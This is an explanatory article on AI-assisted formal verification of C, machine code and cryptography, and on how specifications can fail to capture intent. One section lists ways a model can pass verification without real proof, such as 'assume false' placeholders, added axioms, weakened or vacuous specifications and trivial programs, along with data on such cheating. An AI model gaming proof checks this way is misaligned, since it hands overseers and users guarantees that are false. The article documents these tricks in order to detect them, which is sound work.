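Viverra is meant to help people understand C programs written by a language model. The model adds assertions to its program about what should be true at various points. Bounded model checkers then try to prove each assertion, and Viverra adds the proved ones to the program as comments. If a proof assumes that some unproved assertions hold, the comment lists them. Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) tested Viverra on 17 tasks. In a study with 400 completed tasks, people understood programs better with these comments than without them.

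Viverra proves the comments only for a reduced version of the program. A model first lowers the program's limits so that no loop runs more than a set number of times, which can hide bugs that occur only at full size. Suppose the reduced version of `handle` accepts payloads of at most ten bytes. On a controller with 16-bit sizes, the sum in the check `n + 3 > rec_len` wraps round only when `n` is at least 65,533. The model checkers could correctly prove that every read in the reduced version is safe, while the real program still leaks data from memory.

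### "Verified" programs that prove nothing useful

A model can also get a program accepted without proving what the recipient wanted. For each of the main tricks, there is a mechanical check:

| Trick | Example for `handle` | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a placeholder | Writing `assume false` before the loop | Reject such commands, and list everything the proof depends on |
| Adding an axiom | Declaring that `n + 3` never exceeds `rec_len` | Compare the proof's axioms with an approved list |
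| Weakening the specification | Replacing the postcondition with `true` | Compare the specification and its definitions with a locked copy |
| Adding an impossible precondition | Requiring `rec_len` to be both below 3 and above 10 | Lock the precondition, and find at least one input that satisfies it |
| Writing a trivial program | Replacing the whole body with `return 0;` | Run tests that the model hasn't seen, and try to verify a program known to be useless |

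After the command `assume false`, Dafny will accept any claim, including that `handle` is safe or that 1 equals 2, because anything follows from a false statement. Searching the text for such commands catches the obvious cases but can miss a placeholder in another file that the proof uses. Lean's command `#print axioms` checks everything a theorem relies on, including results from other files, and reports any unproved placeholder or added axiom. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` does much the same.

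Even if the text of a specification is locked, a model could change its meaning by changing the definitions that the specification uses. If the specification says that a reply must be "valid", for example, the model could redefine "valid" to include every reply. Wesselink and colleagues' tool therefore locks those definitions too, and a person has to approve any change. Bursuc and colleagues let models fill in only marked gaps in a file. They also guarded against a model opening a comment in one gap and closing it in another, which would turn the specification between them into a comment, though no model tried this.

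Trivial programs are harder to catch because they come with valid proofs. The postcondition for `handle` permits the function to return either 0 or `3 + n`, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. Permitting 0 only when the header is incomplete, the stated length is too large or the reply wouldn't fit would fix this. Trying to verify `return 0;` against the original postcondition would have revealed the gap. Zhao and colleagues did something similar for some of their harder tasks, checking that removing any part of the specification would allow unwanted programs to pass.

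In AlgoVeri, a language model judged programs that had already passed verification. It rejected 12 of Gemini 3 Flash's 43 Dafny programs, 1 of its 20 Verus programs, and 9 of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18 Lean programs. The rejected programs include placeholders and programs that meet the specification with a simpler algorithm than the task asked for. These counts are not precise rates of cheating, because a simpler algorithm may be safe and the language model's judgments may be wrong.

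Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. They found no cheating that their automatic checks had missed, but about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. Weak specifications also seem to raise scores considerably. GPT-5 solved 38 per cent of the 4,006 Lean tasks that the team had set aside because their specifications were weak, about twice its success rate on the others.

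## Proofs of software in use

These benchmarks consist mostly of small programs that few people will ever run. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published machine-checked proofs about software that people already use. Both companies had agents prove properties of the compiled code, the instructions a processor executes, so that a compiler bug couldn't invalidate the proofs.

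### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with Theorem, a program verification company. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, and Rocq checked the proofs.

To fuzz a library, engineers write a small test program that passes arbitrary bytes to one of the library's functions. For the version of `handle` with a `cap` parameter, the entry point, where the fuzzer hands over its bytes, might look like this:

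```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    static uint8_t reply[65538];
    handle(data, size, reply, sizeof reply);
    return 0;
}
```

Claude turned existing tests of this kind into formal specifications, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In outline, each specification replaces the fuzzer's sample with every input below a size limit:

```
for every data with size < 64 MB:
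    the compiled program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 entry points.

Fuzz tests are a good starting point because someone who knows the library has already chosen functions that handle untrusted data and worked out how to call them. The requirement not to crash is also the same for every library, so nobody had to write 123 separate specifications of correct behaviour. But the resulting guarantee is narrow, since a decompressor that turned every file into zeros without crashing would satisfy it.

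The theorem also covers only the calls that the test makes. The test above passes the true size of the data as `rec_len`. If the real server passes the size of its buffer instead, `handle` will still leak bytes left over from earlier messages, even though the theorem is true.

### Why proofs about machine code are so long

The loop in `handle` has two statements in C. A compiler for RISC-V, the processor design that Anthropic used, might translate it into seven instructions:

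```
loop: bgeu t0, a4, done    # leave the loop if i >= n
      add  t1, a0, t0      # t1 = rec + i
      lbu  t2, 3(t1)       # load the byte at rec + 3 + i
      add  t1, a2, t0      # t1 = reply + i
      sb   t2, 3(t1)       # store it at reply + 3 + i
      addi t0, t0, 1       # i = i + 1
      j    loop
```

A proof about these instructions has to track what the registers (`t0`, `a4` and so on) and memory contain after each one. Machine code has no arrays, only numbered addresses, so the proof must show that the store instruction writes to an address inside the reply and doesn't overwrite something else the program needs, such as the function's return address. In the proof about the C version, the write to `reply` took one line of arithmetic.

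Anthropic's test programs are also statically linked, so each contains its own copy of the library routines it uses. A theorem about the whole program has to cover those routines too, so proving something about even a tiny parser can involve the code that allocates memory. Much of this work is so repetitive that few people would do it, but an agent with a proof checker can.

### What the proof attempts exposed

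An attempt to prove that a program never crashes will fail if the program can crash. РБК-Украина reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs, and describes several:

- A counter in a decompressor could drop below zero and wrap round, which could cause a write out of bounds. The repaired `handle` would have the same kind of fault without its test for short records.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, on a machine with more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer has to get through millions of inputs, so it can't afford many that size.
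- A program read out of bounds only after a particular sequence of operations on files.
- libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, had a vulnerability.
- A logic error let users get round a restriction on loading files. A program with this bug needn't crash, so Claude may have noticed it while studying the code instead of through a failed proof.

Claude also repaired bugs and proved the repaired versions correct. The libraries had been fuzzed for years, so these bugs are good evidence that attempting a proof can find errors that fuzzing misses. They are weaker evidence that the libraries were dangerous to use, because a bug that needs a 64 MB image to trigger it may not matter to anyone. Anthropic and Theorem both stand to gain from the result, but Rocq's check of the proofs doesn't depend on their honesty.

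Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain bugs, because each proof covers only particular properties, inputs and assumptions. The programs are single-threaded, so the theorems do not cover faults that arise when two tasks run at once. The proofs also assume mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and servers use other processors, for which the compiler turns the same source code into different instructions. For example, a proof of the first repair of `handle` would succeed for a 64-bit RISC-V processor, but the same C code is unsafe on a controller with 16-bit sizes.

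### Signal's encryption

A program can leak every secret it holds without crashing. Proving that it keeps its secrets requires a theorem about an attacker as well as the code. Google DeepMind set out to prove such a theorem in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), which applied a system of the same name to libsignal. Libsignal is the standard implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

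Two parts of the protocol matter here. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, using information which that person has left on a server. The second, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the key. Each message gets a new key, from which nobody can work back to the earlier ones, and the two devices regularly mix in fresh secrets. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

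- Handshake secrecy: an attacker can't learn the key on which the two people first agree.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from one of them really does.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after an attacker has had temporary access to a device, later messages become secret again.

Post-compromise security doesn't help someone whose phone the attacker still controls. Libnanews' *Signal* also points out that PQXDH protects confidentiality against quantum computers, but its mutual authentication still relies on an older mathematical assumption that a quantum computer might break.

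### How people and agents divided the work

The work on libsignal went roughly as follows:

1. Agents wrote Lean definitions of AArch64, the instruction set of most phone processors, and of how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave.
2. People worked with a specification agent to turn Signal's security goals into formal statements, and experts reviewed every one.
3. Prover agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model, wrote the proofs without human guidance.
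4. A gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it proved the approved specification.
5. Other agents audited the work and marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to check.

The fourth step stops a prover from substituting an easier statement without notice, which models do when possible. The resulting proof is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million of these lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the compiled program. More than four-fifths of the proof is therefore about individual machine instructions.

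That larger part makes the project new. Researchers had often proved properties of protocol designs, but a programmer can implement a sound design badly. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, roughly 0.4 per cent of the 6.5 million lines. People have to get these right, but nobody needs to read the rest. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take 130 hours, which is a lot for one reviewer but feasible for a small team. The total matters less, and Google DeepMind's own accounts of it differ. The summary of the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines" of proof.

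### What the Signal proofs cover

The theorems are about a small test program, or harness, that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. They don't cover all of the library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) stresses, and they don't cover the Signal app. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attacker who adds code to the app to copy users' messages. The attacker would get the messages even though the encryption still worked as proved.

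Chaudhuri and colleagues also leave the lowest layer of cryptography unproved, relying on contracts and assumptions for routines such as ciphers. For a routine that scrambles a message into a 32-byte code, the contract might be that it writes exactly 32 bytes and changes nothing else. An assumption might be that nobody can find two messages with the same code. Nearly all cryptographers' proofs rely on assumptions like this one, because nobody knows how to prove them. Somebody could prove that the routine meets its contract, but until then, a bug inside it could break Signal's secrecy without making any theorem false.

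Google DeepMind also tested whether the method could tell good code from bad by reintroducing two bugs, which Signal had already fixed, into an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* makes the weaker claim that the protocol couldn't be verified while the bugs were present. A proof of insecurity is conclusive, whereas a failure to verify the code might mean only that the agents weren't good enough.

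The test also helps check the specification. If the four properties had been too weak to exclude the old bugs, the agents might have proved the broken versions secure. But the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers knew what both were.

They found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. Anthropic's experience with 123 libraries was quite different, but the Signal Foundation had already verified parts of its code, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that this earlier work sped up its own. A manufacturer whose pump software nobody has tried to verify should expect its first attempt to go more like Anthropic's.

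### Verified cryptography from Microsoft and Apple

Microsoft and Apple have been working to verify the cryptographic routines that the Signal proofs assume are correct. These routines are good candidates for proof because public standards define exactly what they must compute, so writing the specification mostly means translating the standard carefully.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company verifies Rust code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Engineers turn the algorithm in the standard into a formal specification in Lean. They write the algorithm in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into a mathematical model. With help from AI agents, they prove that the model meets the specification.

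Microsoft writes new code with verification in mind, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic worked with existing code as it was. Microsoft's approach makes the proofs easier because Rust already rules out many memory errors and the theorem concerns a few clear lines instead of hundreds of instructions. But its users have to trust the translation into Lean and the Rust compiler. Microsoft's approach seems more practical for a company about to write a new controller.

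Apple published proofs for two algorithms in its corecrypto library on 22 May 2026. ML-KEM lets two devices agree on a key and ML-DSA signs data, and both should resist attacks by quantum computers. Reinhardt, who wrote about the release, counts 50,000 proof steps and notes that 2.5 billion active devices use the library. Verifying a shared routine takes the same effort however many devices run it, so one proof can benefit many devices. The rest of the software on those devices may still be unverified.

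These results cannot simply be combined. Microsoft's or Apple's proofs would strengthen Signal's only if libsignal called the code those proofs cover and someone proved that the contracts on the two sides matched.

Agents can also write security software from scratch and verify it as they go. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised agents that did this in SPARK for programs that run without an operating system, as many pump controllers do. The agents wrote all 77,700 lines, including code for encrypted web connections and a messaging client, and SPARK's prover confirmed 49,280 conditions. Several critical defects still got past the proofs, according to a summary of the paper. A prover checks only the properties someone has specified, and these programs do far more than any one routine in corecrypto.

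### Does attempting a proof find bugs that review misses?

Category Labs, which develops a blockchain called Monad, claims that its proof work found bugs that leading models had missed in review. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* begins with an argument that reviewers probably leave many bugs behind. Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. If two reviewers find `a` and `b` bugs, and `m` of these are the same, the estimated total is:

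```
total = a × b / m
```

Category Labs warns that the two samples may not be independent, which can badly distort the estimate. If the models tend to miss the same bugs, the estimate will be too low. In the experiment from *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two models' reviews contained 120 correct findings in total, and 35 errors were found by both models. The formula then gives at most about 103 errors, but there were 150.

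The main example concerns transaction fees. To save time, Monad accepts a transaction based on the sender's balance a few blocks (batches of transactions) earlier. The sender may have spent the money by the time the transaction runs, so Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions. The company wanted to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it runs, because a single failure could halt the whole system.

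The first draft of the design checked only the sender's balance at the end of a transaction. But a transaction that Bob sends can trigger a program that empties Alice's account, leaving her unable to pay for her next transaction. People found this mistake in 2025 while building a formal model in Rocq. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same draft and missed it, although it found a different and perhaps subtler mistake.

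Category Labs also tried several models on two later bugs. One was a flaw in a design that let users change the size of their reserve. The other was in the C++ code, which relied on a balance that another transaction could change in the meantime.

| Bug | Model | Ordinary review | With a specification or proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the reserve | GPT-5.2 | Not tried | Found when asked for a counterexample, after proving its own design |
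| Changing the reserve | GPT-5.4 | Found | Not tried |
| Changing the reserve | Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed | Found while attempting a proof |
| Changing the reserve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed, with false reports | Found by reading an old proof of another design |
| Changing the reserve | Claude Opus 4.8 | Found | Not tried |
| Unreliable balance | Claude Opus 4.8 | Missed | Missed when sketching a proof, found when asked for a counterexample |

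Only the trial of Opus 4.6 fits the claim exactly. In the last row, trying to prove the code correct made matters worse, because Opus 4.8 produced a convincing but wrong argument that it was. Opus 4.8 found the bug when Category Labs asked it to look for an input that violated the formal specification. The specification seems to have contributed most to finding the bug.

Anthropic's study of logic bugs, which Help Net Security described, supports this reading. In that study, giving the model the rule that the code broke mattered far more than the choice between reviewing and proving.

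Category Labs says that its sample is too small for firm conclusions. Newer models may also have seen the company's earlier proofs in training, which would explain why some found the reserve bug unaided. The company's practical advice is still worth following. A team should write the specification first, ask a model to find a counterexample, and start on the proof only if the model fails to find one. Agents often need days to finish a proof and may spend them on a false statement, but the same agents often find a counterexample at once when asked.

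When the C++ bug appeared, the company had already proved that the fee rules were sound, but only for a model of the rules. The bug crashed one machine on a test network. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the model, and doing so earlier would have exposed the bug. The corresponding check in Monad's Rust code is still unverified.

### What a proof costs now

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the usual example of how much work formal verification used to take. Its proof took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has only 8,700 lines of C, while its proof has about 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That works out to about 435 lines of verified C per person per year.

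Google DeepMind's agents produced a proof more than thirty times as long in a project that took four weeks. Human labour is a better measure of the achievement than length, because agents have no reason to be brief and proofs about machine code are long anyway. Nine people signed the technical report. If all of them had worked full-time for those four weeks, the total would be 36 person-weeks, well under one person-year, though this may leave out other people's help and the time spent building the system.

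The full cost is unknown, because Google did the work free of charge as research and hasn't disclosed what it spent. Four weeks of work by a team of agents could require a great deal of computing. A pump manufacturer can't yet use this project to budget for similar work.

Smaller projects allow clearer comparisons of work with and without AI. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, verified the part of the programming language Move that checks how programs share memory. A talk published by Lean (2026) reports that the work came to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, or four to five times as long. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled the routine cases, while Sergey had to supply the new ideas, such as how to reason about function calls, which took him two days to work out.

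Philipp reports a much larger saving, with supervision costing 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The two estimates measure different things, because SPARK's prover does many of the steps that Lean leaves to the author, and Philipp's figure excludes the agents' computing. Both also compare a real project with a hypothetical one, as does Category Labs' guess that its first proof, which took four person-weeks in July 2025, would now take less than one.

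As proofs get cheaper, more of a project's budget goes to specifications. The Signal team spent most of its effort on them, and deciding what to prove became the hard part. A company that replaces its proof engineers with agents will still need people who understand both the product and the formal language, and it may need more of them.

### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of a program. The notes *Formal verification goes mainstream* describe the traditional view that updating proofs for code that changes daily was too expensive for almost anything except cryptography. A new version of the prover can also cause problems, as Ochem of AdaCore found with his seven-year-old SPARK routines.

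Proofs about machine code have an extra weakness, because the instructions can change when the source code doesn't. Suppose a new compiler speeds up the loop in `handle` by copying eight bytes at a time, then handling any left over. A proof about the C code still holds, but a proof about the instructions needs a new invariant for the main loop, another for the leftover bytes, and a new argument that the eight-byte reads stay inside the record. In the libsignal proof, this kind of change could affect the 5.3 million lines about the compiled program, but most of the 1.2 million lines about the protocol should remain valid.

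Agents can at least redo a proof after a small edit, as Claude did each time it repaired a library and verified the new version. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of old proofs to reduce the cost further. Neither company has yet reported figures for a year of ordinary releases, which would include feature changes as well as bug fixes. Those figures would be the most useful ones for anyone deciding whether to start.

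A proof covers only the version of the software it was written for, so its age matters as much as its existence. If libsignal's developers fix an urgent flaw, users should install the new version at once, even though the published proofs are about the old one. Makers of safety-critical products can keep their proofs current more easily than most developers, because they already freeze their compilers and provers for certification and many release new software only rarely. They could have agents redo the proof before each release and hold the release back if the proof fails.

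## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof that passes before every release shows only that the code still meets its specification. Whether the software is safe depends on three questions:

1. Does the code meet the specification?
2. Does the specification capture the requirement, meaning what people want the software to do?
3. Is the requirement itself safe?

A proof shows only that the code satisfies its specification, which may still differ from what the user wanted. People usually state requirements in ordinary language, which has no exact meaning that a machine could compare with a formula. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's intent as the set of programs the user would accept, and a specification as defining the set of programs that satisfy it. Because people rarely mention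 everything they want, the specification usually admits some programs that the user would reject. For example, "create a file at /some/path" leaves out the file's contents, its owner and who may read it. No tool can test whether a program matches the user's intent, since only the user knows what that is.

### A proved handler that leaks

Even a proof of the repaired `handle` doesn't prevent the earlier leak, in which the caller passes the buffer's size as `rec_len`:

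```c
static uint8_t rec[1024];                /* reused for every message */
size_t got = receive(rec, sizeof rec);   /* number of bytes that arrived */
if (got > 0) {
    size_t len = handle(rec, sizeof rec, reply, sizeof reply);
    send(reply, len);
}
```

The caller should pass `got`. Suppose `reply` also holds 1,024 bytes, and an attacker sends 8 bytes, 5 of them payload, but states a payload length of 1,000. The limit is 1,021, so `handle` accepts the message. The reply contains the attacker's 5 bytes followed by 995 bytes left over from earlier messages.

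The proof is still valid. Its precondition is true because `rec` points to 1,024 readable bytes, and the last read, at position 1,002, is within them. The postcondition also holds, because it doesn't distinguish newly arrived bytes from older ones. A tool that looks for uninitialised memory would find nothing either, because C fills a static buffer with zeros when the program starts.

The specification lacks a confidentiality property, which would require that if the same message arrives in two runs of the program, the two replies are identical, whatever the buffer held beforehand. The program above violates this property, because if the leftover bytes are all A in one run and all B in the other, the replies differ in 995 places. A Hoare triple describes one run at a time, so engineers can prove a property like this by having the verifier analyze two copies of the program together.

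A simpler rule would also stop the leak by rejecting any message whose stated length exceeds the number of payload bytes that arrived. But only someone who had already thought of false lengths would write it. The confidentiality property also covers leaks nobody has thought of, such as a bug that makes the loop copy from the wrong position.

### An accident in which the software met its requirements

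On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. It raised the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help press the wheels onto the runway, only when both legs were carrying weight or the wheels were turning fast. These rules were sensible because reverse thrust in mid-air can destroy an aircraft.

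The A320 touched down on its right wheels, and its left landing gear took weight only about nine seconds later. Meanwhile, the wheels slid over the water and turned too slowly to satisfy the other condition. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. In their report, the Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the bad weather, but added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes.

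The software met its requirements, so a proof of the code would have succeeded. To see the danger, somebody had to ask whether an aircraft could be on the ground without meeting either condition. That takes knowledge of wet runways and crosswind landings, which isn't built into a verifier.

### Four kinds of specification error

More often, the requirement is reasonable but the specification fails to express it. The main errors are these:

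| Error | What goes wrong | Example for `handle` |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Programs that nobody wants also satisfy it | It requires only that every read is in bounds |
| Vacuous | Its assumptions can never all hold, so it demands nothing | One line limits records to 1,024 bytes, and another, left from an older version, assumes at least 2,000 |
| Silent about an adversary | It covers honest use but not what an attacker might do or learn | It describes the reply only for messages that state their true length |
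| Copied from the code | It repeats what the program does, including the bug | It requires a reply of `n` payload bytes whenever they fit in the buffer |

These errors can overlap. The specification that let the handler leak was both too weak and silent about an adversary.

Tan found weak specifications when investigating why a model scored so well in training. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Tan diagnosed the problem from five logged tasks, so it isn't clear how common it was. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark, and Tan kept the 1,149 rated as faithful, hard enough and not too revealing of the answer. The filter also removed tasks for being easy, and the ratings were a model's opinion, so the number removed doesn't show how many specifications were bad.

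Specifications are also often too weak because they don't require everything else to stay the same. Councilman and colleagues asked models for programs that set an environment variable, a named setting that other programs read. Some of the programs replaced any line that began with the variable's name, so a program meant to change `key` could also overwrite `keys`. Such a program would still satisfy a specification that required only the right value for `key`.

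Vacuous specifications are dangerous because their proofs are valid and often very easy. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a brief second-hand report, describes a contest whose leading entry seems to have won by making its assumption false, though the details are uncertain.

Adversaries are harder to specify because they look for the cases the designers left out. For example, a pump's specification might guarantee the right dose for every genuine message without restricting what a forged one can do. Metz makes a related point in The New York Times, that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

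In another of Tan's examples, the specification already contained the code. The task was to compute the area left on a farm, and the specification required the result to equal the output of a helper function, `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model's program called that helper. The proof shows that the program matches the formula, but if the formula had a wrong sign, the program would have the same mistake and still pass verification.

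### When one model writes both

The same bug is especially likely to appear in both the code and the specification when one model writes both. Suppose one person writes the code and another writes the specification, and each independently misreads 10 of 100 requirements. On average, they both misread only one. When only one of them misreads a requirement, the code and the specification usually disagree and the proof fails, unless the specification merely asks for too little. But if one model misreads 10 requirements and writes both the code and the specification from those misreadings, the two will agree on all 10, and all 10 proofs will succeed.

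A model that derives the specification from the code can copy a bug into the specification, even if it would have understood the requirement. For the leaking program, it might write that the program returns `n` bytes whenever they fit in the buffer. This describes the code accurately, so the proof will succeed. A model that is allowed to edit both files can also change the specification to match the code when a proof fails.

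Having a different model write the specification helps only partly, because models often make the same mistakes. It seems better to have a person write it, or at least to give the model only the requirement and lock the approved specification before anyone writes the code.

Formalising existing code can still be useful. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks). Writing a formal model forces the author to state assumptions, which can expose conflicts between them. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that such a run is very good at finding bugs but doesn't establish that the code is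 correct. They work for a verification company, which benefits if customers think they still need experts, but their conclusion follows from the fact that a proof establishes only the statement that was proved.

### How well models write specifications

On VERINA's small tasks, the best model in 2025 wrote acceptable specifications only about half the time. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) moved closer to safety-critical work, using nine aerospace designs from Lockheed Martin with 58 written requirements. The designs included an autopilot's mode control and a monitor for redundant sensors. In their system, SpecVerify, a language model turns each requirement into a semi-formal specification that people can read, then writes C assertions from it. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, checks the assertions against the code.

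| Tool | Requirements with a usable property | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoSim, from NASA | 54 of 58 | 27 |
| Simulink Design Verifier | 54 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ESBMC | 58 | 27 |
| ChatGPT with ESBMC | 35 | 15 |

Wang and colleagues call the 27 completed checks a verification accuracy of 46.5 per cent. Most of the other checks failed because the solver ran out of time, so this figure doesn't show how many specifications were right. A better measure is how many specifications matched the properties that an earlier team had written by hand. Claude's matched for 46 requirements, which is 79 per cent of the total, or 85 per cent of the 54 for which the team had managed to write a property.

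Some of the mismatches would be hard to notice. Claude wrote two correct assertions in the wrong order, so that each checked the other's requirement. ChatGPT's failures were less dangerous because many of its assertions didn't compile, so nobody would mistake them for a passing check. Both models are old now, and the programs had at most 251 lines, so the scores are weak evidence about current models or large systems.

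Wang and colleagues gave the models the C code along with each requirement, so a model could have copied the code's behavior, errors included, into its specification. Claude evidently didn't just describe the code, because SpecVerify found two errors that the other tools had missed. Its model checker, ESBMC, also helped. One error was in a routine that chose the middle of three sensor values by taking the one closest to their average. If one value is enormous, ordinary computer arithmetic loses the two small ones in the sum, and the routine can pick the wrong value. NASA's tool missed this because it calculated with exact fractions, while ESBMC used the machine's arithmetic.

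SpecVerify also describes a case in which Claude followed a poorly written requirement. The document for the sensor monitor described an error simply as a difference between the signals, but the system was supposed to take a majority vote and treat the signal that differed from the others as faulty. A verification engineer would probably have asked the designers what they meant. Wang and colleagues note that people could catch such problems by reading the semi-formal specification, but their fully automatic runs skipped that step.

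Councilman and colleagues make that step central to Astrogator, their system for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. The user's request becomes a query in a formal language designed to read almost like English. The user confirms the query, and a verifier then checks the generated program against it. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved 83 per cent of correct programs correct and identified 92 per cent of incorrect ones. These figures don't measure how often users would confirm a query that omits something they care about.

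Models also seem to have trouble writing liveness and action properties. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example that every valid message gets a reply. An action property restricts how a system may change from one step to the next, for example that a pump's dose changes only after a nurse confirms it. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026) describes an attempt with a client to get a good property of either kind from Claude, which kept producing obvious invariants. This was a single attempt in March 2026, and the paper says its criticism might soon be out of date.

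### Checking a specification

One way to check a specification is to compare it with other descriptions of the same function. *Clover* (2023) uses three: the code, the formal annotations and the docstring (a comment that explains the function in ordinary language). Dafny checks that the code satisfies the annotations. To test whether the annotations require enough, a language model writes new code from them alone, and Clover compares the results of the new and original code on sample inputs. The model also generates new annotations from the docstring and a new docstring from the annotations. A formal tool compares the new annotations with the originals, and a language model does the same for the docstrings.

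This can expose a weak specification. If the postcondition allows `handle` always to return 0, the model may write exactly that program, and its results won't match the original code's. But a helpful function name may lead the model to write the intended program anyway, which hides the gap. The comparison also can't detect a mistake that all three descriptions share. For the leaking handler, a docstring such as "returns the payload if its stated length fits the buffer" would agree with both the code and the annotations.

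In a mutation check, an engineer or a tool makes a small change to the code, such as deleting a comparison or replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak. Google DeepMind did much the same for Signal when it reintroduced two old bugs. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work, nl2postcondition, that inserted faults deliberately to improve generated postconditions. The postconditions detected 64 historical bugs in a collection of Java programs, but the method relied on existing tests, which limited it to known kinds of failure.

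Some altered programs pass because the change makes no difference. If `while (i < n)` in `handle` becomes `while (i != n)`, the loop still stops at the same point, so a person or another tool has to recognise the change as harmless. A larger limitation is that mutation starts from the existing code. Deleting the length check from the leaking program causes reads out of bounds, and the memory-safety proof fails. The specification therefore appears adequate, even though it permits a bug already in the original program. Mutation would reveal the gap if the engineer started with a correct program and changed `got` to `sizeof rec`, because the altered version would still pass.

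Engineers can also test the specification on concrete examples. The examples should include results it must reject, because even a postcondition of `true` accepts every correct result. For `handle`, one such example is a message with 5 payload bytes, a stated length of 1,000 and a reply of 1,003 bytes. The memory-safety specification accepts this reply, which exposes the problem, but somebody has to think of the example first.

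Testing the finished program can also reveal a poor specification. Inc. Russia reports that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and the article doesn't explain whether the specifications were at fault.

Expert reviewers can add knowledge that the other checks lack. The team that wrote the earlier properties for Lockheed Martin's airspeed monitor assumed that the aircraft's weight is greater than zero. This assumption wasn't in the requirements, and Claude didn't add it. But an expert's assumption also narrows what the proof guarantees. If the weight comes from a sensor that fails and reports zero, the proof doesn't cover that case.

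Experts also make mistakes. In another of the team's properties, somebody had connected part of the logic to a constant 0 when it should have added one. The check therefore ignored inputs above 50 and could have missed a dangerous fault there. Wang and colleagues found the error by comparing the property with a second version written by a model.

Even a specialist team may not guarantee that its code matches its specification. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code agree. Two versions of its verifier, one in Lean and one in C++, gave the same result on every test proof.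 But a person still has to read the Lean statements, and the team provides an interactive viewer to help.

### Is a short specification easier to review?

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped to verify seL4 and later co-founded the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who automate specifications with AI may gain a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. A developer who sees that a machine has checked thousands of proof steps may assume that somebody has also checked what those steps prove, even if a model wrote the specification and nobody read it.

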